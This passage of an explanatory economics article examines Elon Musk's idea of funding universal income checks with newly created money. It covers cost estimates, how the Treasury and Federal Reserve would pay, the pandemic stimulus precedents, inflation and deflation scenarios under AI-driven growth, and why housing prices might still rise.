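Better-off people would have to provide the remaining $784 billion, or the government would have to find it by cutting other spending. Widerquist and Rossbach deliberately leave open how to raise it. They use their 50 percent tax, which would be added to existing taxes, only to measure the cost. They calculate that a family of four near its break-even point would lose about 70 cents of each extra dollar to the combined taxes. Lowering the 50 percent rate would raise the net cost because more households would keep more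 of the payment.

Applying the imaginary tax to existing benefits also lowers the estimate. Someone living on $20,000 of Social Security and other benefits would receive the $16,000, pay $10,000 in tax and end up with $26,000. If the government left those benefits untaxed, that person would have $36,000.

### What the estimate implies for a high income

Doubling a universal payment more than doubles its net cost. Every household that already gains receives the whole increase, and households that used to break even start to gain. Widerquist and Rossbach also estimated the cost of paying $24,000 per adult and $12,000 per child. These payments were 50 percent larger than those in their smaller plan, but the net cost was almost two and a half times as high, at $1.93 trillion, or 6.59 percent of GDP.

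They did not estimate the cost of $3,000 a month, but their figures imply a minimum. Suppose the payment rose by half, to $36,000 per adult and $18,000 per child. The 75 million households that gained from the $24,000 version received $4.08 trillion in payments, so they would get another $2.04 trillion and pay no more tax on their other income. That brings the net cost to almost $4 trillion, or 13.5 percent of GDP, before counting households that would gain only under the larger payment. This is far less than the gross cost of $12.2 trillion, partly because children get half, but still five times the cost of ending official poverty.

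Widerquist and Rossbach's historical figures are more encouraging for Musk. In 1967 the poverty-line payment would have had a net cost of 9.35 percent of GDP. Its cost in 2024 dollars has hardly changed since then, while the economy has grown to more than three and a half times its size. Widerquist agrees with Musk that automation and other sources of growth make a given standard of living cheaper to guarantee. But the official poverty line rises only with prices. A payment set at 120 percent of median wages would rise with wages, so growth would not make it cheaper in the same way.

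The estimate also assumes that most people have incomes to tax. If AI pushed wages down as far as Musk expects, households that would repay their checks through taxes in today's economy would keep them instead, and the net cost would rise toward the gross cost. The money might still exist as profits or cheaper goods, but the government would have to collect much more of it from the owners of the machines.

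## How the Treasury could issue the checks

Musk first hinted at the mechanics in a reply on X, which Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* dates to 21 June 2026. The American Bazaar quotes him as writing, "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury."

News outlets disagree about what he thought this was better than. The American Bazaar describes a discussion about government oversight of AI. IBTimes UK's *Why Trillionaire Elon Musk Believes Only Bitcoin Can Survive* (2026) connects his view to an argument about who should own AI companies, which Vice President JD Vance had stirred up on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. It adds that Musk rejected government stakes in them. None of these reports quotes the post he was answering, but it was more likely about ownership, because "better" implies a comparison with another way of getting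 money to people, and oversight wouldn't do that.

Digital Today cites a 21 June report that Vance said President Trump was open to holding stakes in large AI companies and that taxes alone would not spread the wealth widely enough. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) had compared Trump's voluntary stakes with a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont to make top AI companies pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock, which would go into a public wealth fund. Axios calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Divided among 340 million people, that would be a one-time payment of about $176 each.

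The Treasury could issue checks without the government owning any shares, but it would still need a source of money. IBTimes UK reports that Musk wants to tax successful companies and pay the proceeds to citizens, but gives no quotation. But in an interview with The Economist a month later, Zanny Minton Beddoes asked him whether a universal income would need much higher taxes on capital, and he answered that the Treasury should "just simply issue people checks." When she asked about revenue, he said the government could "create money in the database," as long as the money supply grew more slowly than output. His own words are better evidence than an unsourced paraphrase, so he probably means to fund the checks with new money.

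### From Congress to a bank account

The Constitution bars the Treasury from spending money that Congress has not appropriated. Congress would therefore have to pass a law settling what Musk left open, including who qualifies and how much they would receive. Barrington notes that the "DOGE dividend" Trump floated in 2025 never became law.

An agency then draws up a list of recipients, and the Treasury sends payment instructions to the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. The Treasury's only account is at the Fed, as The Week's *The market for U.S. debt is weirder than you think* explains. For each payment, the Fed reduces the Treasury's balance and adds the same amount to the reserves (deposits at the Fed) of the recipient's bank. The bank then credits the recipient's account. Very few people would get a paper check, because a 2025 executive order told the Treasury to stop issuing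 most of them.

The Fed runs the database, and the Treasury can spend only what is in its account. Musk seems to have previously confused moving money with creating it. McKenna (2025), in *Elon Musk says he and DOGE found 14 'magic money computers'*, quotes him complaining that computers at the Treasury and other agencies "just send money out of nothing." Treasury computers make payments with existing money. McKenna explains that the Fed creates new money by buying assets, traditionally Treasury securities.

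### Three ways to fill the account

The Treasury can fill its account by collecting taxes, by borrowing from investors, or by selling investors bonds that the Fed later buys, which means the Fed in effect finances the borrowing. The table traces a $1,000 check funded the third way. Each cell shows the change to that group's balance sheet.

| Step | Federal Reserve | Banks | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
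| 1. An investor buys a Treasury bond | Owes Treasury +$1,000; owes banks −$1,000 | Reserves −$1,000; owe depositors −$1,000 | Bonds +$1,000; deposits −$1,000 |
| 2. The Treasury pays the recipient | Owes Treasury −$1,000; owes banks +$1,000 | Reserves +$1,000; owe depositors +$1,000 | Deposits +$1,000 |
| 3. The Fed buys the bond from the investor | Bonds +$1,000; owes banks +$1,000 | Reserves +$1,000; owe depositors +$1,000 | Bonds −$1,000; deposits +$1,000 |
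| Total | Bonds +$1,000; owes banks +$1,000 | Reserves +$1,000; owe depositors +$1,000 | Deposits +$1,000 |

If a tax pays for a $1,000 check, the Treasury doesn't need to sell a bond. The taxpayer's deposit falls by $1,000, the recipient's rises by $1,000, and the money supply stays the same.

Ordinary borrowing stops after step 2. The investor has swapped a deposit for a bond and the recipient has a new deposit, so the money supply is again unchanged, but the government now owes interest. If a bank buys the bond for itself, however, the money supply grows, because the bank pays from its reserves and no customer's deposit falls to offset the recipient's new one.

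If the Fed buys the bond, the investor gets a deposit back and the recipient keeps the check, so the public has $1,000 more money than it started with. This is the only one of the three routes that reliably creates money, and the only one that clearly matches what Musk told The Economist.

M2 was about $22 trillion at the end of 2025, so paying everyone $1,000 a month with new money would increase it by about 18 percent in the first year. Paying $3,000 a month would increase it by about 55 percent. Since the M2 series began in 1959, it has grown by more than 18 percent in only one calendar year, 2020, when it grew by about 25 percent.

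### What the law forbids

The Federal Reserve explains that, under the Federal Reserve Act, it can buy Treasury securities only in the "open market," which in practice means mostly from large financial firms called primary dealers. It can't credit the Treasury's account in return for a new bond. The Fed also says its purchases are independent of the government's borrowing decisions and "are not a means of financing the federal deficit."

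The rule that the Fed must buy Treasury securities on the open market is less of a barrier than it looks. Notes on the Crises' *Does Restricting Treasury Purchases to the Open Market Matter* points out that when a security the Fed owns matures, the Fed can swap it for a new one directly with the Treasury. The rule also doesn't limit how much the Fed can buy from dealers who recently bought from the Treasury.

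Congress imposed the rule against direct purchases from the Treasury in 1935. Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Fed's board in the 1940s, suggested that it might have been meant to prevent excessive spending or chronic deficits. Liberty Street Economics (2014), the New York Fed's research blog, calls this implausible because Congress left the Fed free to buy the same securities in the open market. Congress made an exception during the Second World War. In 1947 it limited the Fed's holdings of directly purchased securities to $5 billion at any one time, according to the amendment history at CustomsMobile. It removed that provision in 1979, according to PolicyRisk, and a narrower emergency power expired in 1981.

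If Musk is right about deflation, his plan might not need a change to the Federal Reserve Act. The Fed's legal mandate includes stable prices, so falling prices would give it its own reason to buy bonds on a large scale. Congress would still have to appropriate the money and raise the limit on federal debt, which includes bonds the Fed owns. Congress set that limit at $41.1 trillion in 2025, and the debt had already passed $39 trillion by the spring of 2026. That left room for about six months of $1,000 checks, even if the government borrowed for nothing else.

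But the Fed would decide how many bonds to buy, and it could sell them later or let them mature without replacing them, which would take the new money out of circulation. To guarantee new money for the checks, Congress would have to either order the Fed to buy bonds or let the Treasury issue money itself.

### The pandemic payments

The federal government has already sent money to most of the country three times. Congress set up the payments as advance tax credits, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could use tax returns to work out who was eligible and where to send the money.

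| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law signed | 27 March 2020 | 27 December 2020 | 11 March 2021 |
| Maximum per adult | $1,200 | $600 | $1,400 |
| Maximum per child | $500 | $600 | $1,400 |
| First deposits | About two weeks later | Two days later | Within a week |
| Total | About $270 billion | About $140 billion | About $400 billion |

All three rounds together cost about $814 billion. Paying everyone $3,000 would cost more than that every month.

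The IRS quickly paid people whose bank details it already had. Others waited weeks or months for a paper check or a prepaid debit card, and some threw the card away because it looked like junk mail. People whose incomes were too low to require a tax return were the most likely to miss out. The IRS built an online form for them, but in September 2020 it was still writing to about 9 million people who had not claimed a payment they might have been owed.

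The rules for the first two rounds excluded adults whom someone else claimed as a dependent, such as many college students and disabled people. The first round also excluded most citizens who filed jointly with a spouse who had no Social Security number, although Congress later reversed this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that almost 1.1 million early payments had gone to people who had died.

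The US has no register of everyone who lives there. Tax records are a decent substitute while most adults have income to report, but they would become less complete if AI put millions of people out of work for good, and the people who most needed Musk's checks could be the hardest to find.

The Treasury borrowed the money for all three rounds while the Fed was buying Treasury bonds. The Fed increased its holdings of them from about $2.5 trillion in early March 2020 to nearly $5 trillion a year later, an increase of three times the total cost of the checks. The combined effect was much like the third route, and economists still argue about how much it contributed to the inflation that followed.

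But the Fed's goal in 2020 was to repair the bond market, not to fund checks. Menand and Younger (2026), in a law journal article, explain that it authorized unlimited purchases because the market's breakdown threatened the wider financial system. They also find most attempts to justify those purchases under the Federal Reserve Act unsatisfying. The pandemic therefore shows that the government can deliver payments while the Fed creates money, but not that the Fed will create money again whenever Congress wants to send checks.

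### Ellen Brown's case for Treasury money

Ellen Brown, an attorney who founded the Public Banking Institute, responded to Musk's April post by arguing that the Treasury should issue the money itself, without the Fed and free of interest and debt. Banks create nearly all money today by making loans, so new money reaches the economy as somebody's debt. Brown thinks this stops working when machines do most of the production, because machines don't buy food or clothes, and people without wages can't afford them. She proposes creating money in step with output and distributing it evenly to the whole population.

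Her precedents are the paper money of the American colonies and the "greenbacks" that Abraham Lincoln's government issued during the Civil War. She also cites the constitutional power to "coin Money." That power belongs to Congress, though, so the Treasury would need a new law. Current law caps greenback-style notes at $300 million, less than a dollar per person. Another law may offer a loophole, because it lets the Treasury mint platinum coins of any value. Some commentators have suggested depositing a trillion-dollar coin at the Fed, but the Treasury and the Fed both rejected the idea in 2013. Congress would also still have to appropriate the money before anyone could spend it.

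Brown is right that the route affects who gets new money first. When the Fed buys bonds, the money goes first to the sellers, who are mostly financial firms and investors, while a universal check would reach everyone at once.

Her claim that the money would be interest-free is much weaker. Once people deposited their checks, banks would hold more reserves, as they do in the last row of the balance-sheet table. The Fed pays interest on reserves to keep short-term interest rates where it wants them, and it would owe that interest no matter which agency created the money. At a rate of 4 percent, the reserves from one year of $1,000 checks would cost about $160 billion a year. Congress could forbid those payments, but that would weaken the Fed's control of interest rates and push the cost onto banks and their depositors.

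Brown also argues, mistakenly, that public debt can never be repaid because banks create the principal of a loan but not the interest. Banks pay out much of the interest they collect to staff, shareholders and depositors, who spend it, so borrowers can earn it back. The same dollar can be used for many interest payments in a year.

### Could the government stop?

The standard objection to paying people with new money is that elected governments would find it hard to stop. Voters notice a check immediately, while any rise in prices comes later and has several possible causes. Brown acknowledges that the colonies tended to print too much, but argues that AI will create the opposite problem, too little money for too many goods. Even if she is right, someone would still have to decide how much to issue each year and cut the amount if the forecast is wrong.

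Two recent federal payment programs ended, which makes the objection less worrying. The pandemic checks stopped after three rounds. From July to December 2021, the government also paid most parents up to $300 a month for each child, and Congress let those payments lapse even though they were reaching the families of about 60 million children. But in both cases the law set an end date, so the payments ended without Congress having to act. A permanent payment would continue until Congress voted to end it, and in the future Musk expects, many recipients would have no wages to fall back on.

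One possible safeguard is to let the Fed choose the amount. Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chairman, suggested such an arrangement in 2016 as an emergency remedy for a weak economy. Congress would create a special Treasury account, the Fed would add as much new money as it thought consistent with its goals for jobs and inflation, and Congress would decide how to spend it. That would make overprinting less likely, but it would be an unreliable way to fund an income that people live on. If inflation returned, the Fed would want to put less into the account, and people's checks would shrink as their living costs rose.

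## Would output growing faster than money prevent inflation?

Musk gave his fullest account of inflation in his July 2026 interview with The Economist. When Zanny Minton Beddoes objected that issuing checks without revenue would cause inflation, he answered that "inflation is simply the ratio of money to goods and services." He said that if output rose by 1,000 percent, the government could create money and prices would still fall, as long as the money supply grew more slowly than output. He predicted that "deflation will be the issue, not inflation," and called his reasoning "just a statement of fact."

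Musk has worried about falling prices since at least 2022. He said AI could fix the national debt but would cause "significant deflation" (Pringle, 2025, *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*). In April he wrote that the real danger was "massive disinflation," which the Henry George School of Social Science's *What Would Henry George Say?* takes to mean lower prices. (Economists normally use that word for inflation that slows but stays above zero.) In September 2022, he warned that another interest rate increase could send prices down sharply (Fortune, 2022). The Fed later raised rates above 5 percent, and inflation slowed, but deflation did not follow. That forecast had nothing to do with robots, so its failure is only weak evidence against the new one.

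### The quantity equation

Musk's ratio is part of the quantity equation, which economists write as

*MV = PY*

Here *M* is the money supply, *V* is velocity (the number of times a year people spend the average dollar), *P* is the price level, and *Y* is real output (the quantity of goods and services). Both sides equal total spending in dollars. M2 is $23.5 trillion and GDP is roughly $32 trillion, so velocity is now about 1.4.

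Suppose that over a year money grows by *m*, velocity by *v*, prices by *π* and output by *g*. The two sides stay equal only if

*(1 + m)(1 + v) = (1 + π)(1 + g)*

When the changes are small, multiplying them together adds almost nothing, which leaves

*inflation ≈ money growth + velocity growth − output growth*

If velocity is steady, inflation is money growth minus output growth. It is negative whenever output grows faster than money, so Musk's conclusion follows if both conditions hold. Strictly, the ratio of money to output gives the price level, and inflation is how fast that ratio changes, but Musk's slip doesn't affect his argument. The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* criticizes him for treating prices as a simple ratio, and some prices could indeed rise while the average, *P*, fell.

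MacCulloch, an economics professor at the University of Auckland, compared an earlier version of Musk's rule with Milton Friedman's famous one (MacCulloch 2025). Friedman wanted money to grow at the long-run growth rate of output, which would keep prices level. Under Musk's rule, money grows more slowly than output, which produces deflation. Moneywise reports that in October 2024 Musk reposted, with a "100%" emoji, a clip in which Friedman blames inflation on "too much government spending and too much government creation of money." Creating money for checks is compatible with Friedman's point about money creation, provided the amount isn't excessive.

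The simple rule fits the past year well. M2 grew 5.9 percent in the year to October, according to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*, and Musk puts recent economic growth at about 2 percent. With steady velocity, prices should have risen about 3.9 percent, and consumer prices rose 3.7 percent.

One good year doesn't prove much, though, because the equation is true by definition. Economists calculate velocity by dividing GDP by the money supply. The equation can't be used to predict inflation without assumptions about velocity and output, so Musk's phrase "statement of fact" applies only to the arithmetic.

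### Ten years of $3,000 checks

Musk didn't say when output would be 1,000 percent higher, but he expects "amazing abundance" by 2036, so ten years is a fair reading. An increase of 1,000 percent makes output eleven times as large, which takes growth of 27 percent a year. Suppose the government pays everyone $3,000 a month, the Fed creates all the money for it, velocity is steady, and the money supply grows in no other way. The payments would then add $12.24 trillion a year to M2, which is now $23.5 trillion.

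In the first year, money grows by 52 percent and output by 27 percent. Dividing 1.52 by 1.27 gives 1.20, so prices rise by 20 percent. The approximate formula, which is only good for small changes, would give 25 percent. Each later year adds the same $12.24 trillion to a larger money supply, so money growth drops to 34 percent in the second year and 9 percent in the tenth, while output keeps growing by 27 percent.

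The table compares this with an economy with the same checks but ordinary growth of 3 percent a year. All price changes are relative to today.

| After year | M2 | Output in the fast case | Prices in the fast case | Prices if output grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35.8 trillion | 1.3 times today's | +20% | +48% |
| 2 | $48.0 trillion | 1.6 times | +26% | +92% |
| 4 | $72.5 trillion | 2.6 times | +18% | +174% |
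| 6 | $97.0 trillion | 4.2 times | −2% | +245% |
| 8 | $121.5 trillion | 6.8 times | −24% | +307% |
| 10 | $145.9 trillion | 11 times | −44% | +361% |

So even if Musk's 1,000 percent growth happens, serious inflation would come first. Prices would not return to today's level until the sixth year. After two years a $3,000 check would buy what about $2,375 buys now, and after ten years it would buy what $5,320 buys now.

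With 3 percent growth, prices end up 4.6 times as high as today, and the check buys only about $650 worth of today's goods. Congress would face heavy pressure to raise the check. Raising it every year in line with prices would require creating more money each time, and prices would be about 32 times today's level after ten years. In the fast case, the same policy would do little harm. Prices would peak 38 percent above today's level and end up 37 percent below it.

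The fast case also rests on assumptions that favor Musk's argument. It leaves out the money that banks would go on creating by lending. If that added another 5.9 percent, first-year inflation would be 24 percent. More importantly, the example has output growing by 27 percent from the first day, while a real boom would probably start slowly. Musk also expects a slow start. In a post of 18 September, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026), he guessed that AI would double US growth to about 4 percent in 2027, "Maybe even more."

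With 4 percent growth in the first year, the checks would raise prices by 46 percent. Output could still reach eleven times its present level by the end of the decade if it then grew 30 percent a year, and the final price level would be the same. But first-year inflation would be more than twice as high.

### The largest check that would not raise prices

By the same equation, if output grows by 27 percent, M2 can also grow by 27 percent without raising prices. That would allow $6.4 trillion in new money in the first year, enough to pay each of 340 million people about $1,560 a month. The payment could rise by 27 percent a year and would pass $3,000 a month in the fourth year. If that growth happened, a program that started smaller and grew with output could deliver the income Musk wants without the early inflation.

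If output grows 4 percent, the money supply can grow by $941 billion without raising prices. That would cover checks of about $230 a month per person, but only if all the new money went into them. In the year to October, M2 grew by $1.31 trillion without any checks. On Musk's forecast for 2027, then, money is already growing too fast to keep prices level, and creating more of it for checks would add to inflation.

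In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Widerquist grants that Musk's prediction is possible but calls it "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking," because nobody can rely on it to fund an income year after year. He argues that at some point the people who gain from the checks will spend more, and the government will have to get wealthier people to spend less. He thinks a well-targeted tax is the best way to do that.

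In the fast case of the worked example, taxes would have to take back $5.9 trillion, or 48 percent of what the government paid out, to keep prices level in the first year of $3,000 checks. With 3 percent growth, they would have to take back 94 percent.

Even those figures are right only if a dollar of tax reduces spending as much as a dollar of benefit increases it. A rich investor who pays an extra $1 million in tax may just save $1 million less, in which case the tax shrinks the money supply but hardly reduces demand for goods. The tax would then have to be larger, or fall on people who would otherwise have spent the money.

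### How long people hold their money

The Mises Institute, which promotes free-market "Austrian" economics, disputes the assumption of steady velocity, arguing that Musk leaves out the demand for money. Even if the amounts of money and goods don't change, prices fall when people want to keep more in the bank and so spend less, and rise when they want to keep less.

This is correct, and the effect can be large. If velocity rose by 10 percent in the first year of the fast case, prices would rise by 32 percent instead of 20. If velocity fell by 20 percent, prices would fall by 4 percent.

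Changes in velocity can help or hurt Musk's argument, depending on what people expect. If they expect prices to fall, they have a reason to hold on to their money, because it will buy more later. Velocity then falls, and the government can create more money than the simple rule allows. If they expect large checks to cause inflation, they will try to spend before prices rise, which pushes prices up sooner. Musk's prediction that "money won't matter" in 2036 would have the same effect if people believed it, because they would have little reason to save dollars that will soon be useless.

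The US economy grew rapidly between the Civil War and the First World War, but that growth did not prevent inflation once the money supply expanded fast enough. Consumer prices fell by more than 40 percent between 1866 and 1897, then rose until 1914 as new gold from South Africa and the Klondike, and a cheaper way of extracting gold from ore, increased the money supply.

The earlier period fits Musk's rule less well than it seems to. According to figures in Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), money grew by about 6 percent a year from 1879 to 1897, faster than output. Under Musk's rule, prices should have risen, but they fell because Americans were keeping more money relative to their incomes as banking spread.

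Evidence from other countries is also mixed. The Institute for New Economic Thinking examined 47 countries that produced 91 percent of world GDP. In most cases, rapid growth of the money supply did not lead to high inflation, and much of the high inflation did not follow rapid money growth. These findings weaken both the view that new money always raises prices and Musk's confidence that the ratio of output to money determines whether they rise. They provide little reassurance that a program could increase M2 by half in a single year without causing high inflation.

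### Inflation after the pandemic payments

The pandemic is the closest thing to a test of Musk's plan, because the government sent out checks while the Fed was creating money. In 2020, M2 grew by about 25 percent, output shrank by about 2 percent, and prices rose 1.4 percent. Prices would have risen by more than a quarter if velocity had held steady, but it fell by about a fifth within months as people were stuck at home with less to spend money on.

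The inflation came later, with consumer prices rising 7 percent in 2021 and the annual rate passing 9 percent in June 2022. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2023, M2 grew by about 35 percent and output by about 9 percent. By Musk's rule, prices should have risen by about 24 percent over those four years, which is fairly close to the actual 19 percent, though the rule was useless over one year.

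Steve Hanke, a Johns Hopkins economist who served on President Ronald Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, predicted with the economist John Greenwood that inflation would be 6 to 9 percent in 2021. Fortune (2022) credits Hanke with a string of accurate forecasts based on the money supply, and reports that Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, also believed the large increase in money had driven up prices. But forecasting inflation for a particular year requires judging when people will spend their savings, which can't be determined from the ratio.

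It is harder to say how much the checks themselves contributed. *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (2022), by Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared the US with rich countries that had given households less. It estimated that US income support may have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), by Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, attributed most of the early surge to energy and food prices and to shortages of goods such as cars. The findings are partly compatible, since heavy spending helped cause the shortages.

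Neither study measures the effect of the checks alone, and the checks made up only about a sixth of federal pandemic relief. Blaming them for all 3 points, let alone the whole 7 percent, would be a mistake.

A permanent payment would probably raise prices more per dollar than the pandemic checks did. When Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber surveyed people about the first check, recipients had spent or planned to spend about 40 percent of it on average, with the rest going to savings and debts. People often save a windfall, but they tend to spend most of an income they expect to continue. Musk's monthly checks might therefore raise prices without the year of delay that followed the first check in 2020.

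### Whether output could grow that fast

Musk told The Economist that large numbers of intelligent robots would create a "quasi-infinite economy." Hanke thinks this is nonsense. TechSpot quotes him as saying that AI "requires huge amounts of water, power, and physical capital," and that people who expect it to be nearly free are confusing it with ordinary software, which costs little to run once written. He also argues that replacing all workers would cost businesses more than employing them.

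Musk concedes part of this. In the same interview, he said companies outside China were making AI chips faster than new electricity was coming online, but he called AI's water use negligible. He proposes putting data centers in orbit to address the power shortage.

Hanke's argument is good evidence that output can't become infinite, but Musk's claim about inflation only requires output to grow faster than money for several years. Scarce electricity could hold growth well below 27 percent a year, especially early on, which would be enough to bring the fast case closer to the slow one. But today's running costs are a poor guide to those in 2036. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, among others, expects them to fall as the technology gets more efficient.

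In his reply to Musk, Sanjeev Sanyal accuses him of assuming "a finite set of consumer demands" (Business Today, 2026). Sanyal says the world already has more than even the richest person of 1800 could have imagined, so by Musk's logic there should be no inflation in the 21st century.

Sanyal is right that abundance doesn't stop inflation by itself. Output has grown enormously since 1800, yet prices are far higher because money grew even faster. But Musk's rule would predict that. Wanting more things doesn't raise the general price level unless people also have more dollars or spend them faster. Sanyal's argument is stronger against Musk's claim that money will lose its purpose once robots supply more than "any human could possibly consume," because that claim depends on people running out of things to want.

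His prediction that the payments would bankrupt any government also needs some qualification. A government that creates its own currency can always pay a bill in that currency, but it can't guarantee what the money will buy. The danger for Musk's version is therefore inflation more than default.

### What falling prices would do

If Musk is right about deflation, it would cause its own problems. People who expect lower prices often put off buying, as Fortune explained when Musk raised the subject in 2022. In the tenth year of the fast case, prices fall by 14 percent, so waiting a year to buy a $40,000 car would save more than $5,600. People wouldn't wait forever, since they already buy computers and televisions that they know will soon be cheaper. But if enough of them waited, velocity would drop and prices would fall further.

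Deflation also makes debts harder to repay, because a loan contract fixes the number of dollars the borrower owes. Someone who earns $6,000 a month and pays $2,000 toward a mortgage spends a third of her income on it. If she loses her job to AI and lives on a $3,000 monthly check, the same payment takes two-thirds. Cheaper food and clothes don't lower the payment. Once prices have fallen by 44 percent, the $2,000 she pays each month could buy what $3,550 buys today.

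The ten-year example is much less alarming for the economy as a whole. Total income in dollars rises more than sixfold because the money supply does, so today's debts become small compared with national income. People whose own dollar incomes had fallen would still struggle to repay their debts, including many of the displaced workers Musk proposed the checks for.

This would differ from the Great Depression, when prices and incomes fell together. Between 1929 and 1933, US prices dropped by about a quarter and GDP in dollars nearly halved. Irving Fisher argued in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933) that such a collapse reinforces itself. Borrowers sell what they own to pay off loans, and repaying a bank loan destroys a deposit. The smaller money supply pushes prices down further, which makes the remaining debts harder to repay.

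Deflation caused by robots would look more like that of the late 19th century, when output was growing. Even then, farmers had to make fixed mortgage payments while crop prices fell, and they were angry enough to make the currency a central issue in the 1896 presidential election.

Musk's hope that AI will solve the national debt is hard to reconcile with deflation. If the amount of money and the rate at which it is spent stayed the same, GDP in dollars would too, however much more the country produced, and a debt of more than $39 trillion would remain the same share of GDP. The government would still save money as prices fell, but it would have to use those savings to repay debt and couldn't also spend them on checks.

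### How the Fed could offset deflation

The Fed aims for inflation of 2 percent a year, so it would try to keep prices from falling, first by cutting interest rates. Lower rates encourage people to borrow and spend, and each new bank loan creates a deposit, so both velocity and the money supply tend to rise.

Interest rates can't go far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay a bank to keep their money. After that, the Fed can buy bonds, but if the sellers hold the new money, prices may barely respond. Checks would probably work better, since many recipients would spend them. Friedman imagined something similar in a 1969 thought experiment, in which a helicopter drops money on a community.

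So Musk's plan makes sense as a remedy for deflation. But the Fed's response also means that a boom in output need not cause deflation. Whether output grows "far in excess" of money, as Musk claims it will, depends on policy as well as technology. The Fed is currently dealing with rising inflation, which its July report highlighted, according to *Money supply features in first Fed monetary policy report under Warsh* (Campbell, 2026). If the government started mailing out newly created money under those conditions, the Fed would probably raise interest rates or sell bonds to counteract it.

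The 2 percent inflation target allows slightly larger checks than zero inflation would. If output grew by 27 percent a year, M2 would have to grow by about 30 percent to keep inflation on target. That is $7 trillion in the first year, and sending everyone about $1,700 a month would be a reasonable way to supply it. With the 4 percent growth that Musk expects in 2027, M2 could grow by $1.43 trillion. If M2 grew by $1.31 trillion without any checks, as it did in the past year, the remainder would cover checks of about $30 a month per person.

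## Which prices would not fall

Particular prices can change a lot even when the average is stable. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), goods other than food and energy that cost $100 in 1982–84 cost $169 in October 2026. Shelter that cost $100 in 1982–84 cost $433, and medical services that cost $100 cost $657. The average for all items was $338.

Musk could be right that the federal checks would not raise the general price level, but people living on them might still struggle to afford a home.

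### What Earle and Rai expect to stay scarce

The economist Peter Earle, writing in The American Spectator, expects AI to cut the cost of digital services, standardized manufacturing and logistics. But he argues that it won't create more land in Tokyo or Manhattan and can't quickly remove the limits on energy networks. It also won't increase human attention or the supply of positional goods, which are valuable because few people can have them. For example, improving every school would not increase the share of schools in the top tenth.

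Earle adds that new money doesn't increase spending on everything equally. Someone who already gets software and clothes for almost nothing may put an extra $1,000 toward a better apartment. He also warns that creating money for years can hold down borrowing costs and encourage bad investments. This warning applies to Musk's plan if the Fed buys bonds to finance the checks. Large bond purchases tend to lower mortgage rates, which would push up house prices further.

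Pratyush Rai, who runs the software company Merlin AI, made the point more bluntly in a post that Fox Business quotes. If everyone gets a high income, he wrote, "everyone's competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle." People compete for schools partly by competing for houses, because most American public schools admit children by address. Robots might build everyone an apartment like the penthouse Musk promised, but they could not put every apartment on the top floor.

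Rai overlooks that equal checks narrow the gap between what richer and poorer households can bid for homes. A household earning $200,000 can bid ten times as much for a house as one earning $20,000. If both also receive $36,000, the richer one can bid only about four times as much. The poorer household can then compete for homes it could not afford before, although someone else has to give them up.

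### Robot-made goods and a fixed stock of homes

In a hypothetical town, 100 households spend money only on housing and robot-made goods. Each household earns $60,000 a year. It spends $40,000 on 40 crates of goods at $1,000 each and $20,000 on rent for 1,000 square feet at $20 a square foot.

Robots now produce ten times as many goods, while the amount of housing stays the same. The government creates money and sends every household $90,000. Total earnings don't change in the first year, and households still spend two-thirds of their income on goods and one-third on housing.

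Total spending rises from $6 million to $15 million. Households spend $10 million of it on 40,000 crates, so a crate costs $250. They spend the other $5 million on 100,000 square feet, so rent rises to $50 a square foot. Goods are 75 percent cheaper and housing is 150 percent dearer. Weighted by what households used to spend, the average price has not moved:

*(2/3 × 0.25) + (1/3 × 2.5) = 1*

A $90,000 check is exactly large enough to produce that result. (An index that also took account of how many more goods people now buy would show a fall.)

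What a household can buy depends on what has happened to its earnings.

| | Before | After, same earnings | After, no earnings | After, doubled earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, including the check | $60,000 | $150,000 | $90,000 | $210,000 |
| Crates of goods | 40 | 400 | 240 | 560 |
| Square feet of housing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,400 |

If everyone's earnings stay the same, each household gets ten times as many goods and the same home at a higher rent. Rai is right about the homes, but these households are still much better off.

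Suppose AI puts half the households out of work and their earnings go to the other half. Average prices are unchanged, and a jobless household has $90,000, 50 percent more than it used to earn. It can buy six times as many goods as before, but it has to move into a home 40 percent smaller.

A larger check would help with this only slowly. If the check is *C*, a household without earnings can afford

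*1,000 × C / (C + 60,000)*

square feet. A $540,000 check would get it back to 900 square feet, but average prices would be four times as high as before. Taxing the households that still have earnings would shift housing toward the jobless without that inflation.

### If people run out of goods to want

Robots alone don't raise rents in this town. Without the checks, a crate would cost $100 and rent would still be $20 a square foot, because the example assumes households always spend a third of their income on housing, which real households might not do.

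*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply and a third good that stands for everything else. In the model, automation raises the rent on the fixed good only if total spending on the automated good falls. If automated goods become 90 percent cheaper and people buy five times as many, they spend half as much on them and can use the savings to bid for homes. If people buy 20 times as many, they spend twice as much and have less left for rent.

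If robots supply more than people can consume, as Musk predicts, rents would probably rise, because people who already have all the goods they want would spend their extra money on things robots can't make. In Song's model, the rent then rises toward a limit set by people's total resources.

In Song's model, a household's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of its share of spending power and the share of that good it owns. About two-thirds of American households own their homes and would be largely protected from higher rents, so the burden would fall on renters and on young people who haven't bought yet. The model leaves out new construction, which could weaken its result, and competition for status, which could make people bid even more for the best locations.

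### Baumol's cost disease

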